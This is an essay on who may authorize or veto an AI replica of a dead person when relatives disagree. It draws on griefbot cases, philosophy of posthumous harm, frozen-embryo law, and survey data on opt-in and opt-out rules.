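# Who may authorize or veto an AI replica of a dead person when the claimants disagree

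## What an AI replica is and why people disagree over one

An AI replica is a computer system that produces new text, speech or video imitating a particular person. Journalists and scholars also call replicas of dead people griefbots, deadbots or generative ghosts. A bereaved relative or friend can exchange messages with the replica, hear a copy of the dead person's voice, or watch a video likeness that answers them.

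A widow may want to hear an AI replica of her husband in the evenings, while his daughter finds the idea unbearable. When survivors disagree like this, the practical question is who can authorize a replica, who can veto it, and what happens when their answers conflict. Authorizing a replica here means giving permission that makes it legitimate to create or use one. A veto is a refusal that is enough by itself to stop a replica, so if the daughter has a veto, the widow's permission alone is not enough.

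How many families face this is unclear. Marketplace's *Talking with AI ghosts of loved ones* described a growing market in October 2026. The Week's *AI griefbots create a computerized afterlife* quotes the journal Nature as reporting that there are more than half a dozen ready-made platforms and that developers estimate millions of people use them. But Justin Harrison, founder of You, Only Virtual, one of the better-known firms, put its user base only in the thousands, according to the University of Georgia's copy of *AI Chatbots Let People Keep Dead Loved Ones Alive. Should They?*, a 2026 magazine article. Part of the gap may come from people who build replicas on general companion-chatbot platforms, which the same article says are cheaper and easier for many users.

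### How people make replicas

Making a replica usually starts with what the person left behind. *The Making of Digital Ghosts* (Spitale and Germani, 2025) lists social media posts, emails, text messages, photographs, videos and voice recordings. One way to use this material is fine-tuning, which *Digital Doppelgängers and Lifespan Extension* (2024) gives as an example of how to build a person's "digital twin". A language model first learns from a huge body of general text how sentences tend to continue. Fine-tuning then trains it further on one person's writing, which shifts its output towards that person's vocabulary, phrasing and usual subjects.

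A replica can be made from much less material. Anthony, a 55-year-old lab technician in the magazine article, spent $30 on a companion platform called Botify a month after his cousin died of a heart attack. He supplied descriptions of his cousin's personality, memories they shared and some images. Doug Adams, in the same article, cloned his late mother's voice from more than 100 of her TikTok videos, using the voice-generation company ElevenLabs. These cases matter for disputes because an executor, the person who manages what the dead person left, can refuse to open the laptop and the email account, but a relative with a good memory or a folder of public videos can still build a replica.

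Some products only play back what the person really said or wrote. In 2018 Amy Kurzweil digitized her grandfather's handwritten papers for "Fredbot", a chatbot that answered questions with passages from his writing. The company StoryFile has sold interactive video interviews recorded in advance. Tikvah's *I shall go to him but he will never come back* (2026) recounts how a StoryFile producer had Peter Listro, who had blood cancer and less than a year to live, say stock phrases such as "bye for now" to a camera in his living room. Disputes over playback products resemble disputes over who may watch home movies.

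The term "AI replica" refers to a system that generates new words, which raises a different problem. Morris and Brubaker (2024), in *Generative Ghosts*, distinguish producing novel content from "merely parroting" what someone made while alive. A language model composes likely sentences, which may not be true. Rebecca Nolan trained a voice bot on recordings of her father, who had died when she was 14. Beauchemin (2026), in *AI ghosts are a ‘tool of our age’*, reports that the bot described a childhood camping trip that never took place, and that Nolan repeatedly told it, without success, to draw only on the recordings.

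Better engineering might reduce such errors, but it would not remove the whole objection, because even a replica with a flawless memory would produce sentences that the dead person never chose. Spitale and Germani point out that a person might be content for the family to read a diary after the funeral, but not for an AI system to use it to make new statements in that person's name.

The person who makes a replica also shapes it. In *Remember You*, Li and Lan (2026) interviewed 26 users and found that they selected the material, corrected the output, and filled gaps from imagination, producing an idealized figure that mixed real memories with their own hopes. Later, the AI-generated memories blurred with the users' real ones. Harrison, describing the replica of his own mother, asked, "How do I build my mom, for me?" So two relatives who both want a replica may still fight, because the replica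 a wife builds from her messages will differ from one a brother builds from his.

Replicas come as text chat, voice, or video that can imitate a call with the dead person. Spitale and Germani report prices from a few dollars for a text chat session to thousands for a custom video avatar, though some Chinese companies have animated a single photograph into a speaking figure for as little as 20 yuan, about three dollars. At the lowest prices, cost no longer limits who can make a replica and so start a dispute. A copied voice or face can also involve legal rights that a text imitation may not.

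### Replicas from before and after a death

Some people help make their own replicas. Jason and Melissa Gowin, a Pennsylvania couple, built avatars of themselves after she had a stroke and doctors diagnosed him with cancer. They uploaded material to You, Only Virtual and filled in long questionnaires. Their ten-year-old son now talks to "Robo-Dad" a few times a week, though his father is still alive. CBS News' *AI simulations of loved ones help some mourners cope with grief* recounts that when Michael Bommer was terminally ill with colon cancer, his wife, Anett, told him that after his death she would miss being able to ask him questions.

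In other cases, a survivor creates the replica. In 2016 Eugenia Kuyda made a chatbot from the text messages of her friend Roman Mazurenko, who had died in an accident. Joshua Barbeau used a website called Project December to simulate his fiancée eight years after her death. OpenAI, whose language model then powered the site, cut off the site's access over concerns about imitating real people without their explicit consent. Nolan began her father's bot 15 years after he died, using recordings made when nobody could have had such a use in mind.

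*Griefbots, Deadbots, Postmortem Avatars* (Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska, 2024) makes a finer division into three cases. A person may hand over their own data to create a replica, or consent to a relative or friend making one. In the third case, someone else supplies the data without the person's explicit and meaningful consent.

Taking part while alive is good evidence that the person wanted some kind of replica, but weaker evidence about everything else. Listro's son persuaded him to sit for the cameras, and agreeing to say "I love you too" for his family does not clearly mean he agreed to appear in an advertisement or in court. The system can also change after the person gives permission. Robo-Dad improves with use, so the Gowins' son helps train it by talking to it, and in ten years it may differ a good deal from what his father approved.

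### Donors, recipients and interactants

Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska also name the roles people have in relation to a replica. The *data donor* is the person whose data goes into the replica. A *data recipient* holds data that could be used to make it, typically because they exchanged messages with the donor. A *service interactant* is someone meant to talk to the finished replica. One person can have two of these roles. In their hypothetical example, Bianca uploads her late grandmother's texts and voice messages to an app and then chats with the replica, so she is both recipient and interactant.

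Distinguishing the roles is most useful when different people hold them, as in another of the invented cases. Henry, aged 67 and in palliative care, secretly builds a replica of himself with a service called Stay and names his adult children, Rebecca and Simon, as the people it should contact. After the funeral both receive a link. Simon ignores it and gets a stream of reminders, including emails generated by the replica. Rebecca finds the conversations comforting, then exhausting, and after a long talk with her brother she asks the company to deactivate the replica. The company refuses because Henry prepaid for twenty years and deactivating it would breach his contract.

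In this case, only the dead man agreed to the replica, and a provider (the company that builds or hosts a replica) holds the living to his choice. Discussions of consent usually focus on dead people who never agreed. A rule based only on the donor's wishes would give Rebecca and Simon no say, although they are the ones getting the emails.

People outside all three roles can also object. When fans in China made an avatar of the singer Qiao Renliang after his death, his parents were outraged. They said the video "exposed scars" and that nobody had obtained their consent. The fans had not made the avatar for them, but that hardly settles whether the parents should have had a say. Spitale and Germani count the question of who gets to decide among the hardest in the field.

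### What survivors disagree about

Some disagreements are over whether a replica should exist at all, and even people who have used one are divided. Andy O'Donnell, quoted in The Week, cried with relief when he heard his father's voice again. Nolan regrets making her bot. She used to talk to her father in her head, but she told Beauchemin that he now seems to live inside a computer instead. Most Canadians in a recent survey said they would not use such a chatbot after losing a partner. There is not yet enough research to predict how a family will react. *Designing Conversations with the Dead* (2026), itself a user study, found no earlier studies of people's hands-on experience with generative ghosts.

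Relatives may also disagree about how a replica is used, and one who accepts a private replica may object to a public one. The parents of Joaquin Oliver, a student whom a gunman killed at a school in Parkland, Florida, in 2018, first used a replica privately to hear their son's voice. In 2025 the journalist Jim Acosta interviewed it as part of the family's campaign for tougher gun laws. The same year, an avatar of Chris Pelkey, the victim of a road-rage killing, delivered a statement in an Arizona court at the sentencing of the man who shot him. His sister, Stacey Wales, took part in a panel on the unsettled law and ethics of such avatars, and O’Grady (2026) covered the panel in November in *‘Digital resurrection’ leaves legal, moral questions to the living*. Both families spoke for their dead with evident conviction, but if a parent or sibling had thought the message wrong, the avatar would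 still have delivered it in the dead person's voice.

Commercial use of a dead person's likeness adds money to the dispute, and such use predates generative AI. In 1997, a vacuum-cleaner commercial used a digitally manipulated image of Fred Astaire, a decade after he died (Michigan Public, 2025).

Melissa Lunardini, chief clinical officer of the grief-support service Help Texts, warns that a mourner who loses access to a replica may feel that they are losing the person twice. The timing of an objection can matter almost as much as the reasons for it. A veto before anyone has built the replica disappoints the person who wanted it, but a veto two years later takes away something they have come to rely on.

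### The comparison with frozen embryos

Courts have faced a similar conflict over frozen embryos. In fertility treatment, a clinic can fertilize one person's egg with another's sperm outside the body. The fertilized egg becomes an embryo as it begins to develop, and those two people are its progenitors. Couples often freeze embryos for later. If they separate, one may want to use the embryos to have a child while the other wants nobody to use them.

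The Tennessee Supreme Court first confronted such a case in *Davis v. Davis* in 1992. Flannery, in *Rethinking" Embryo Disposition Upon Divorce*, traces the problem to couples who never wrote down what should happen on divorce, and to agreements that courts will not enforce on grounds of public policy. He counts three methods that American courts have used since *Davis*:

- Under the *contract approach*, the court enforces what the parties agreed in advance.
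- Under *contemporaneous mutual consent*, a use may go ahead only if all the deciders agree when it is to happen, whatever they signed earlier.
- Under *balancing of interests*, the court weighs what each side stands to gain or lose and decides for one of them.

None of these was designed for replicas, and an embryo, unlike a replica, can become a child. The argument for using them anyway is that disputes over embryos and replicas both concern something personal that comes from more than one person. An embryo has two progenitors, and a replica often draws on shared records, meaning messages, photographs and recordings that involve the dead person and someone else. For example, a husband's half of twenty years of texts makes little sense without his wife's half.

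Ordinary property rules fit both badly. Scottish divorce law does not treat stored embryos as property, so a court there cannot decide who should own them, though it could order one party to pay the storage fees. Progress Educational Trust's *Till death do us part* reports a speaker's warning that if a couple's embryos came from donor eggs and donor sperm, neither partner can withdraw consent and no court can allocate the embryos between them.

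Treating the disputed material as property would not help much either. A court dividing a couple's possessions can give the house to one and the savings to the other, and each can then use their share as they like. If it gives their embryos to one partner, the other may become a genetic parent against their will. A dead father's messages are easy to divide, since each of his two children can have a full copy. But a copy doesn't help the child who objects to a replica, because the other child can still build one.

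## Who has a claim, and what each claim rests on

A person can have a good reason to care about an AI replica without having a right to decide about it. Their claim might support a power to authorize the replica, a power to veto it, or only *standing*, which here means a right to be notified and heard but not to decide.

The power to authorize a replica and the power to veto one don't always belong to the same person. Suppose a planned replica of a man will draw on fifteen years of letters between him and an old friend, including what she told him about her divorce. She has a strong reason to keep her letters out of it, but that gives her no power to approve a replica his family doesn't want. If the man's will allows his wife to make a replica, she can authorize one, but it doesn't follow that she can stop his brother from making another. A nephew who starts getting the replica's messages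 in the family group chat has neither power, though someone should presumably hear his complaint.

### The dead person

The dead person's claim rests on autonomy, privacy and reputation. While alive, people decide what to do with their own words and voice, and they can settle some matters in advance for after their death. In *Rights of the Dead* (2009), Smolensky points out that American law mostly upholds wills, burial requests and choices about organ donation even when the living would prefer something else. Privacy covers the drafts, searches and messages a person never meant their family to see. Reputation matters because a replica can make someone sound crueler or more foolish than they were, in what seems to be their own voice.

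Privacy and reputation are mostly reasons to refuse or restrict a replica. Only autonomy gives much support for authorizing one, since a person can consent to a replica as well as refuse it.

American law protects the privacy and reputation of the dead unevenly. New York's highest court declared in 1895 that whatever right of privacy a woman had ended when she died. According to the law-review article *Postmortem Privacy*, lawyers have repeated that doctrine for nearly 130 years while courts and legislatures kept making exceptions to it. Where protection exists, it is often limited. Bartholomew notes in *A Right to Be Left Dead* (2024) that families can win damages for emotional distress when someone publishes photographs of a death, but not when someone publishes embarrassing pictures from earlier in the person's life. Rhode Island lets people sue over defamatory obituaries, but only if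 they appear within three months of the death.

Bartholomew thinks this makes sense because later generations need to be free to reassess the dead. But replicas don't fit the pattern well. An embarrassing photograph gets older every year, whereas a replica can attribute new statements to a dead person thirty years after the funeral.

### Can a replica harm someone who has died?

Epicurus argued that death is nothing to us, because death is absent while we exist and we no longer exist once it comes. If he was right, a replica that appears after a person's death cannot harm that person. Ernest Partridge made a modern version of this argument in a 1981 article that Smolensky discusses. He argued that only a sentient being can have interests and that a dead person's desires are already complete, so nothing that happens now can affect them.

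On this view, a daughter who says "Dad would have hated this" can't be protecting him. Her distress still counts, and so does her mother's comfort. But any veto would rest on the daughter's own claim, and she would have to justify it by the replica's effects on living people.

The philosopher Joel Feinberg replied that many of our interests concern what happens in the world and have little to do with how we feel. A man whose friends slander him suffers harm to his reputation even if he never hears about it. It is hard to see why his death would cancel that harm if his ignorance doesn't. Smolensky makes the same point about a neighbor who spreads lies about a man who has just died.

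The obvious objection is that the man with the disloyal friends still exists, while a dead person does not. The philosopher George Pitcher answered that the victim of a posthumous wrong is the person who once lived, not the corpse. He thought this didn't require causes to work backwards in time, even though the wrong comes after the victim's life is over. If the world ended during the next American presidency, the current president would already be the second to last, though no future event would have changed the present. Similarly, if a woman spends her last years determined that nobody should simulate her, and her son later does, it was already true while she lived that her wish would fail.

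Whether that is a harm depends on what makes a life go well. What her son did with her messages changed nothing the woman experienced, so anyone who thinks only experience matters will say she lost nothing. Feinberg and Pitcher's answer appeals to people who think it matters whether the things we care about really happen, as well as whether we believe they do.

If Feinberg and Pitcher are right, anyone who exercises a veto on a dead person's behalf acts as an agent. The daughter would have to ask what her father wanted. She couldn't refuse a replica just because she finds it creepy, or waive his refusal just because she misses him. A surviving interest can also favor a replica. If a father badly wanted his grandchildren to talk to one, a daughter acting for him might have to allow it even if she hates the idea.

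Smolensky develops a legal theory on Feinberg's side of the argument. Under the Will Theory of rights, only someone able to make choices can hold a right, so neither the dead nor people in a coma have any. Under the Interest Theory, which Smolensky adopts, rights protect interests, which a person who can no longer choose may still have. Smolensky's main evidence is that judges regularly speak of the dead as having rights, and that people feel bound to honor a dead person's wishes even when doing so disadvantages them. This is good evidence of what people believe, but it doesn't show that the belief is true. Smolensky also limits posthumous rights according to their importance, how much time has passed, whether anyone can still carry them out, and whether they conflict with the interests of the living, so even a real surviving interest might not amount to a veto.

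*Postmortem Privacy* argues that the best reasons to respect the wishes of the dead lie with the living, so one can respect those wishes without believing that the dead can be harmed. Living people, whom the article calls "future-decedents", care about how others will treat them after they die. Relatives and friends, the "relational-living", have an interest in how others treat someone they loved. Kobe Bryant's widow, for instance, won a lawsuit after photographs of his body at the crash site circulated. Society also has an interest in treating the dead with respect.

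This view gives considerable weight to a clear written refusal, because people can only feel secure about their own instructions if others' instructions are followed. But if a son ignores his mother's refusal and nobody ever finds out, it is hard to name a living person who is worse off. A defender can say that a rule with secret exceptions reassures nobody, but that defends the rule without appealing to any wrong done to the mother. If she left no instruction, most of the weight shifts to the relational-living (the living people who had a relationship with her), who in a family dispute are the people who disagree.

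Law about the dead also leaves unresolved who can be harmed (Kozlovski, Harbinja and Dobbe, 2026, *The Many Faces of Indeterminacy in Interactive Deadbots*). In practice, the philosophical disagreement matters less when the dead person wrote "no replica" than when they said nothing. If they said nothing, it is worth asking an objecting relative whether they are reporting the dead person's wishes or their own. Only Feinberg and Pitcher's account treats reporting the dead person's wishes as a way to protect that person.

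### Partners, and whether intimacy is enough

A surviving partner usually knows the dead person best, holds many of the records, and has lost the most. Joshua Barbeau's simulation of his fiancée, Jessica Pereira, is a good test of how strong a claim this gives a partner. He gave Project December some of her old texts and Facebook messages and a short description, and the language model wrote new lines in her manner. In *Beloved Afterlives*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) found no public record that Pereira had authorized such a simulation. They argue that Barbeau's intimacy with her helped him judge whether a line sounded like her, but did not settle whether he had the right to create new speech in her name.

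That seems right. He had the messages because she had sent them to him, and people confide in a partner partly because they trust the partner to use what they hear with restraint. Closeness could not settle a dispute either, if one arose, because Pereira's parents could also have claimed it, and for more years. Shi and DiFranzo found no objection from anyone else close to her, but they caution against treating that silence as the family's consent.

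The best defense of Barbeau is that he didn't need anyone's authority. He was alone with messages he already had, and what he did was similar to a widower writing imaginary letters from his wife. As long as he kept the simulation of Jessica private, nobody else had to encounter it. I find no easy answer to this defense in the consent-based literature, and it weakens the case for letting relatives veto purely private use.

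It does not show that he could have authorized a public account in her name, which her family and friends would have come across.

A partner can also get authority directly from the dead person. According to a German press report that Shi and DiFranzo cite, Michael Bommer's replica was to belong to his wife, Anett, who could decide whether to delete it. Her authority would come from his arrangement with her and would hold even though she was unsure whether she would ever use the replica.

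### Children, and one son's version of a father

Children's claims rest on kinship and their own loss, and siblings share both equally. But siblings have different memories of the parent, and they may also have different ideas of what a faithful replica would sound like.

Muhammad Aurangzeb Ahmad, a computer scientist in Washington state, lost his father, Mushtaq Ahmad Mirza, in October 2013. McDonald recounts in *Professor Talks About Using AI to Re-Create Deceased Loved Ones* that Ahmad was the youngest sibling. His older brothers already had children who knew their grandfather, and Ahmad wanted the same for the children he hoped to have. In 2016 he built a text chatbot from letters, text messages and interviews with his father. Ahmad translated the interviews from Punjabi himself, so some of the bot's source material is in the son's wording.

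Ahmad's relationship with his father also shaped the data. In Love and Radio's *Insufficient Data* (2022), the bot responds to a mention of Friday prayers by telling Ahmad to forgive everyone who has wronged him. Ahmad explains that his father said this at least every Friday, because Ahmad used to call then. A brother who lived in the same house would have heard other things. When the bot drifts from the father he remembers, Ahmad says, "I just prune those branches." He also made it reply that it had insufficient data if anyone typed "I love you", as a reminder that it wasn't real.

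These choices were careful, but only one son made them. A brother who remembered a funnier or more short-tempered man might find the result pious and strange. None of these accounts mentions an objection from Ahmad's brothers, but the bot's answers could prompt one. Spark Dialog's *My Friend the Chatbot* describes Ahmad's children asking the bot, "Who is your favorite grandchild?" The bot avoided the question. If it had named one of them, their cousins, who had known their grandfather, would have had reason to be hurt.

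In NYU Tandon's *Looking for closure, a grandson built a ghost in the machine*, Julia Stoyanovich, who directs New York University's Center for Responsible AI, says a bot simulating one person should have different versions for different users, with barriers to stop information leaking between them. Each of Mirza's sons could then have a replica he recognized as his father. Stoyanovich warns that the ways of combining data can be arbitrary and may give an entirely different result the next day, so pooling everyone's records into a single family version would not be a neutral alternative. But separate versions only help siblings who disagree about accuracy, and they make things worse for a sibling who objects to any replica.

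Ahmad's mother also had a claim, as the widow. By the 2022 recording, he had not shown her the bot. He feared she would cry, and thought she might question the point of it, since for many traditional people "when somebody is gone, they're gone." His wife, Fiza, wanted to show it to his mother and brother. Ahmad agreed that he should share it eventually, but thought "obligation" too strong a word. His reluctance was kind, and notice itself can hurt, which is a fair objection to any rule that relatives must always be notified. But his reluctance also meant that the person with perhaps the strongest reason to object had no chance to do so.

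Kinship alone doesn't settle a dispute between siblings who want opposite things. If every child can authorize a replica, any one of them can have it made over the others' protests, and if every child has a veto, any one of them can stop it. It is much easier to justify hearing all the children than giving each of them either power.

### Parents

Parents make most decisions for a young child, so they have some basis for deciding about a replica if the child dies. If their child died as an adult, that authority had already ended, and the parents' claim rests on their relationship and their grief.

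Parents have used this claim both to support AI replicas and to oppose them. Joaquin Oliver's parents supported the avatar that spoke about gun laws, and parents of other shooting victims used AI copies of their children's voices to lobby Congress. Qiao Renliang's father wanted an AI-generated video of his son greeting fans taken down.

The refusal is easier to defend because taking down a stranger's video leaves Qiao with the words he really said, while a political avatar attributes new words to a person who can't disown them. Kozlovski and colleagues note that Chris Pelkey's courtroom avatar reportedly delivered a script his sister had written, so a known person chose every sentence and could answer for it. With a generative avatar like Oliver's, the parents approve the system without knowing what it will say.

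Still, a parent's veto has limits even against strangers. Shi and DiFranzo point out that the Qiao family's objection doesn't make them owners of all public memory of their son. Fans can keep singing his songs and telling stories about him. But the family can plausibly resist a video that makes him appear to greet people he never greeted.

### The other party to shared records

Friends, former partners and colleagues may have a claim even without a family tie to the dead person, because a replica can contain private information about them. Their claim rests on their own privacy, so it doesn't depend on whether the dead have interests. A woman who exchanged intimate messages with a man thirty years ago can reasonably demand that nobody feed her side of the exchange to a language model. But if his family can build the replica without those messages, her claim gives her no ground to stop it.

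One side of a conversation often reveals the other. If a dead man once wrote to a woman, "I'm so sorry about the baby," his message reveals a good deal about her even after someone deletes her messages. In such cases, she would need to keep his replies out of the replica as well.

People who hold shared records may also be tempted to claim too much authority over them. Eugenia Kuyda built a bot of her friend Roman Mazurenko from texts he had sent her. *Generative Ghosts* reports that the bot was publicly available through social media and app stores, and that his friends and family had mixed reactions. Kuyda's part in the conversations gave her a strong claim to reread them and to decide what happened to her own words, but it is much harder to see how it gave her the authority to offer strangers Mazurenko's manner of speaking.

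### The estate and the provider

An executor's claim comes from an appointment to act for the heirs. It can cover the dead person's laptop, unpublished letters and any contract with a replica company. Under some state statutes, the heirs also inherit rights in the person's voice and likeness. The executor may be a bank officer who never met the person. Such an executor can have good grounds for withholding the letters or licensing a commercial, but has no special insight into whether the person would have wanted a replica to comfort their spouse.

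An estate can also have a financial reason to keep the dead talking. Bartholomew reports that David Bowie's official Instagram account grew to 1.9 million followers in the years after his death, and that this was "pivotal" in persuading a buyer to pay $344 million for control of his music. *Postmortem Privacy* criticizes current law for basing rights mainly on commercial value. It argues that the law should protect everyone, famous or not, and help survivors limit commercial uses of the dead.

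The provider's claim is the weakest morally, though the provider often has the most practical control. It rests on contracts and ownership of the system. A company can decline to host a replica, as OpenAI did when it cut off Project December, but it can't stop a customer from using another provider. A provider's willingness to host a replica doesn't replace permission from the dead person or the family. In *The specter of corporate necromancy*, Zohny (2025) argues that replicas remain vulnerable to exploitation indefinitely, and that this may undermine any value they have as a way to continue relationships. A provider that earns a monthly fee from one relative is also a poor judge of another relative's complaint.

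### Relational authority

Shi and DiFranzo's *relational authority* is the most developed attempt to fit these claims together. On their account, authorization is spread across people, records, providers and audiences, and its scope changes as a replica becomes more generative, lasts longer or reaches more people. Bommer's consent, for example, was strong evidence that he wanted a replica, but his initial consent can't cover everything that could change later, such as which model the system runs on and who controls it.

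Shi and DiFranzo propose giving affected people standing to object to a replica, but not an equal veto. Someone could seek notice or a review because the replica uses their data or shared records, because they are family or represent the estate, or because they have encountered the replica directly. The provider would then have to accept the objection for review, preserve the disputed material, state who authorized the replica and on what basis, and explain the outcome. They audited the public pages of 93 systems and concluded that most made it much easier to create a replica than to object to one.

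This approach has advantages over asking who owns the dead person. It lets Ahmad's mother be heard without letting her delete her son's work on her word alone. It also allows small remedies that leave the rest of the memorial in place. A former partner can have a photograph removed, or a brother can have the voice paused while someone checks whether the dead person agreed to it.

Disputes are harder to resolve when no small remedy will do. Shi and DiFranzo say that a provider should publish who makes the decision and whether anyone can appeal, but they don't say who should decide or what would justify ruling for one side. In their example of a pet memorial, two people cared for a dog together. One uploads photographs and sets up messages in the dog's voice, and the other accepts the photographs but rejects the messages. The dog never had a view about replicas, so there are no instructions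 to follow. A review could establish who took each photograph and still not settle whether to allow the messages.

Shi and DiFranzo leave open who should decide. They could fairly defend this by saying that they set out to make authority traceable, and that different families and legal systems may want different deciders. But in the meantime, the account holder gets their way if the replica keeps running during the review, and the objector does if the provider pauses it. Even after a widow and a daughter have both had a full hearing, someone still has to decide between them, and that person needs a rule to apply.

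## Finding out what the dead person wanted, and what to assume when they said nothing

Anyone deciding between the widow and the daughter should first find out whether the dead man said what he wanted. A clear answer may settle the dispute, or at least narrow it. Often the family has only ambiguous evidence, such as a form he signed with a replica company or a joke he made over dinner, and each relative interprets it in their own favor.

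### Ranking the evidence

The best evidence is a specific written instruction that describes an AI replica and states what the person would allow. A useful instruction covers whether the replica may produce new sentences, who may use it, whether it may appear in public, and when it should end. Even a good instruction can go out of date, since someone who agreed to a clumsy text chatbot in 2022 may never have pictured a video call with a convincing likeness. A provider's sign-up form is also written evidence, but it is weaker because the provider chose the words and a ticked box is a poor sign that the customer read them. Whether the form is legally binding is a separate question from what it shows about the person's wishes.

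A will comes next. Its formality leaves less doubt about who made it and when, but most wills deal with property. A man who leaves "my computer and all my accounts" to his wife has decided who gets the files, but not whether she may use them to build a replica of him. A will can also come too late if the family reads it after a grieving son has built a replica. De Gruyter's *Resurrection Consent* (2024) warns that the legal effect of putting replica wishes in a will is uncertain and varies by jurisdiction. Masaki Iwasaki, a legal scholar at Seoul National University, still recommends that people with strong wishes write them down in some form, so that at least the family knows them.

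A person's participation in recordings is harder to interpret, because agreeing to be recorded doesn't mean agreeing to have a replica say new things. When Peter Listro recorded himself for StoryFile, he knew every sentence his family would hear because he said it himself. A language model trained on the same footage could give them advice he would have thought foolish. Muhammad Ahmad's father answered his son's interview questions, but people agree to such interviews so their children will remember what they said.

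Helping to build a replica that generates new sentences, as the Gowins did, is much stronger evidence of what a person wanted, but only for that replica and its intended users. A woman who makes one so that her husband can ask how she cooked a certain dish has given little indication of whether he may let a journalist interview it. Likewise, an actor who licenses a likeness for a film hasn't agreed to a replica that serves as a private companion for a former spouse.

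Casual remarks are weaker evidence, partly because the person reporting the remark is usually one of the people in the dispute. The meaning of a remark also depends on what prompted it. If a man said "never do that to me" after watching a television drama in which a widow gets an android copy of her husband, he may have been objecting to the android rather than to all replicas. It helps to know who else heard the remark and whether the person reporting it mentioned it before the dispute began. If two relatives on opposite sides remember the same words, that is fairly good evidence.

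Inference from character is the weakest evidence of what the dead person wanted. Private people sometimes want very much to leave something behind for their children, so "he was a private man" is not a strong reason against a replica. Likewise, a woman who loved gadgets might have hated the idea of being made into a replica. Character is a better guide to what someone would have said on a subject than to whether they would have wanted a machine to say it for them, and relatives easily confuse the two questions.

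This order is only a rough guide. What a woman told three friends in her last month may be better evidence of her wishes than a form she signed ten years earlier.

### When instructions conflict

Suppose a woman signs a note in 2024 refusing any AI clone of her voice, and in 2026 makes a will leaving all her recordings to her husband. A later instruction should normally replace an earlier one, because people can change their minds, but only if both deal with the same question. The refusal stands here because the note and the will deal with different questions, and she can want her husband to have the recordings without wanting him to clone her voice.

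Many apparent conflicts between a dead person's statements are differences in scope. If a man allowed a text replica for his grandchildren and later wrote that he wanted "nothing of me in public", the family can follow both instructions by keeping the replica private. A broad later statement is a weak reason to set aside a narrow earlier one, since the person may not have had the replica in mind when writing it.

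When a person's instructions really contradict each other, the later one should usually win, though a late consent deserves a closer look if the person was very ill and the family was pressing for it. Refusing a replica should arguably also be easier than permitting one. If a man signs up with a provider and later tells both his sister and his doctor that he regrets it, it would be odd to disregard this because he never filled in another form. But accepting spoken refusals could reward an objecting relative for reporting a change of heart that never happened, so a second witness or a text message matters a good deal.

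If nobody can tell which of two contradictory instructions came later, waiting is safer. The family can still build the replica next year if they learn that the person's permission came last, but nobody can undo a year of conversations with a replica the person had refused. The drawback is that a ninety-year-old widow may die before she can use the replica.

### What people say about replicas of strangers and of themselves

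When people leave no instruction, as many do, the outcome depends on the default rule. An *opt-in* rule forbids a replica unless the person consented, while an *opt-out* rule allows one unless the person refused. Legal scholars have proposed both, mostly on theoretical grounds, and Iwasaki wanted to know what the public thought.

In August 2023 Iwasaki surveyed 222 American adults through an online panel, leaving out anyone who failed a comprehension question. Respondents read about Catherine, a woman in her twenties who dies in a car accident. Her friends are thinking of paying a company to recreate her as a "virtual android" from her texts, audio and images, but they don't know what she would have thought of it. Respondents rated how socially acceptable this would be on a five-point scale, then rated it again assuming her parents had agreed. Finally, Iwasaki told about half of them, chosen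 at random, that Catherine had agreed to this while alive, told the others that she had refused, and asked for a third rating.

| What respondents knew | Acceptable | Neutral | Unacceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catherine's wishes unknown | 11% | 12% | 77% |
| Wishes unknown, parents agreed | 27% | 16% | 57% |
| Catherine had agreed | 58% | 17% | 25% |
| Catherine had refused | 3% | 8% | 89% |

The gap between consent and refusal was about two points on the five-point scale. It was widest among people who had first called the plan unacceptable, so many of them seem to have objected to the missing consent rather than the technology. De Gruyter reports that around 40% did not find a replica acceptable even with consent, but that figure includes neutral answers. Only a quarter of respondents called it unacceptable.

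Iwasaki also asked respondents to imagine themselves in Catherine's place, and 59% said they would not want their friends to recreate them, while 28% said they would agree to it.

The argument for an opt-in rule combines these numbers with a simple model. Under opt-in, people record their consent only if the net benefit they expect from their own replica outweighs the effort of recording it. Under opt-out, they record a refusal only if their dislike of the idea outweighs that effort. People whose feelings are too weak to outweigh the effort record nothing under either rule, so they can end up as replicas under opt-out but not under opt-in. If most people dislike the idea, opt-in protects those who dislike it only mildly, and it also saves effort. On the survey's figures, at most 28 people in a hundred would need to record a wish under opt-in, against as many as 59 under opt-out.

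The model also includes what relatives gain, and a large enough gain could shift the result toward opt-out. Iwasaki thinks this unlikely, since people who respect a dead person's refusal would get little from a replica made against it. But for simplicity the model assigns every relative the same benefit, which is wrong when a widow would gain from a replica and a daughter would suffer from it.

The table arguably supports opt-in more directly than the model does, because respondents judged a replica of someone whose wishes were unknown almost as harshly as a replica of someone who had refused.

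Still, the survey used one small American sample and one story. Catherine was young, friends wanted the replica, and a "virtual android" sounds stranger than a chatbot on a phone. A respondent who wouldn't want friends to recreate them might feel differently about a husband of forty years doing so. The survey also predates much of the current market. The more recent Canadian finding is about using a chatbot of a dead partner, and not wanting to talk to a replica is different from not wanting to become one. Iwasaki calls the case for opt-in tentative and notes that default rules can themselves change what people prefer.

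Larger surveys would fix some of these problems, but no survey can show what one dead person wanted. If 59% of people would refuse, that person may still have been among the 28% who would agree. A majority's preference also doesn't determine what anyone has a right to do.

### Opt-in, opt-out and a relative's best judgment

The case for opt-in is that people should not have to take steps to avoid something they may never have imagined. Opt-in also leaves the work to those who want a replica, who have a reason to do it. The most serious objection is that it amounts to a ban on replicas of people who died before the technology existed, such as Rebecca Nolan's father, who could not have consented to a voice bot. Even now, many people who would have said yes will die without giving consent, and their widows and widowers will be unable to have a replica made.

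An opt-out rule treats a dead person's silence as permission. Its defenders can say that many people don't mind what happens to their messages after they die, that the comfort to the living is real, and that anyone who does mind can say so in a sentence. This argument works much better for someone who died last year after reading about griefbots than for someone who died in 2005, because people can only refuse what they have heard of. Treating the second person's silence as permission attributes to them a choice they never made. An opt-in rule has the same problem, because it treats that silence as a refusal.

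A third option is to let a relative judge what the person would have wanted, instead of relying on a fixed assumption. In medicine this is called substituted judgment, and families already do it for patients who cannot speak. A wife of thirty years knows things about her husband that no default rule can take into account. But Iwasaki's respondents gave this kind of authority only a little weight. Agreement from Catherine's parents raised acceptance of a replica from 11% to 27%, compared with 58% when Catherine herself had agreed.

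The main objection is that relatives find it hard to keep their own wishes out of the answer. In another part of the survey, only 17% of respondents would agree to the replica when they imagined being Catherine's parents, compared with 28% when they imagined being Catherine. Those imagining themselves as parents were stating their own preference, not guessing their daughter's, so this doesn't prove that parents guess badly. It does show that parents who answer with their own wishes will often give a different answer from their child's. When two relatives both claim to know what the dead person wanted, the rule offers no way to choose between them except by going back to the evidence.

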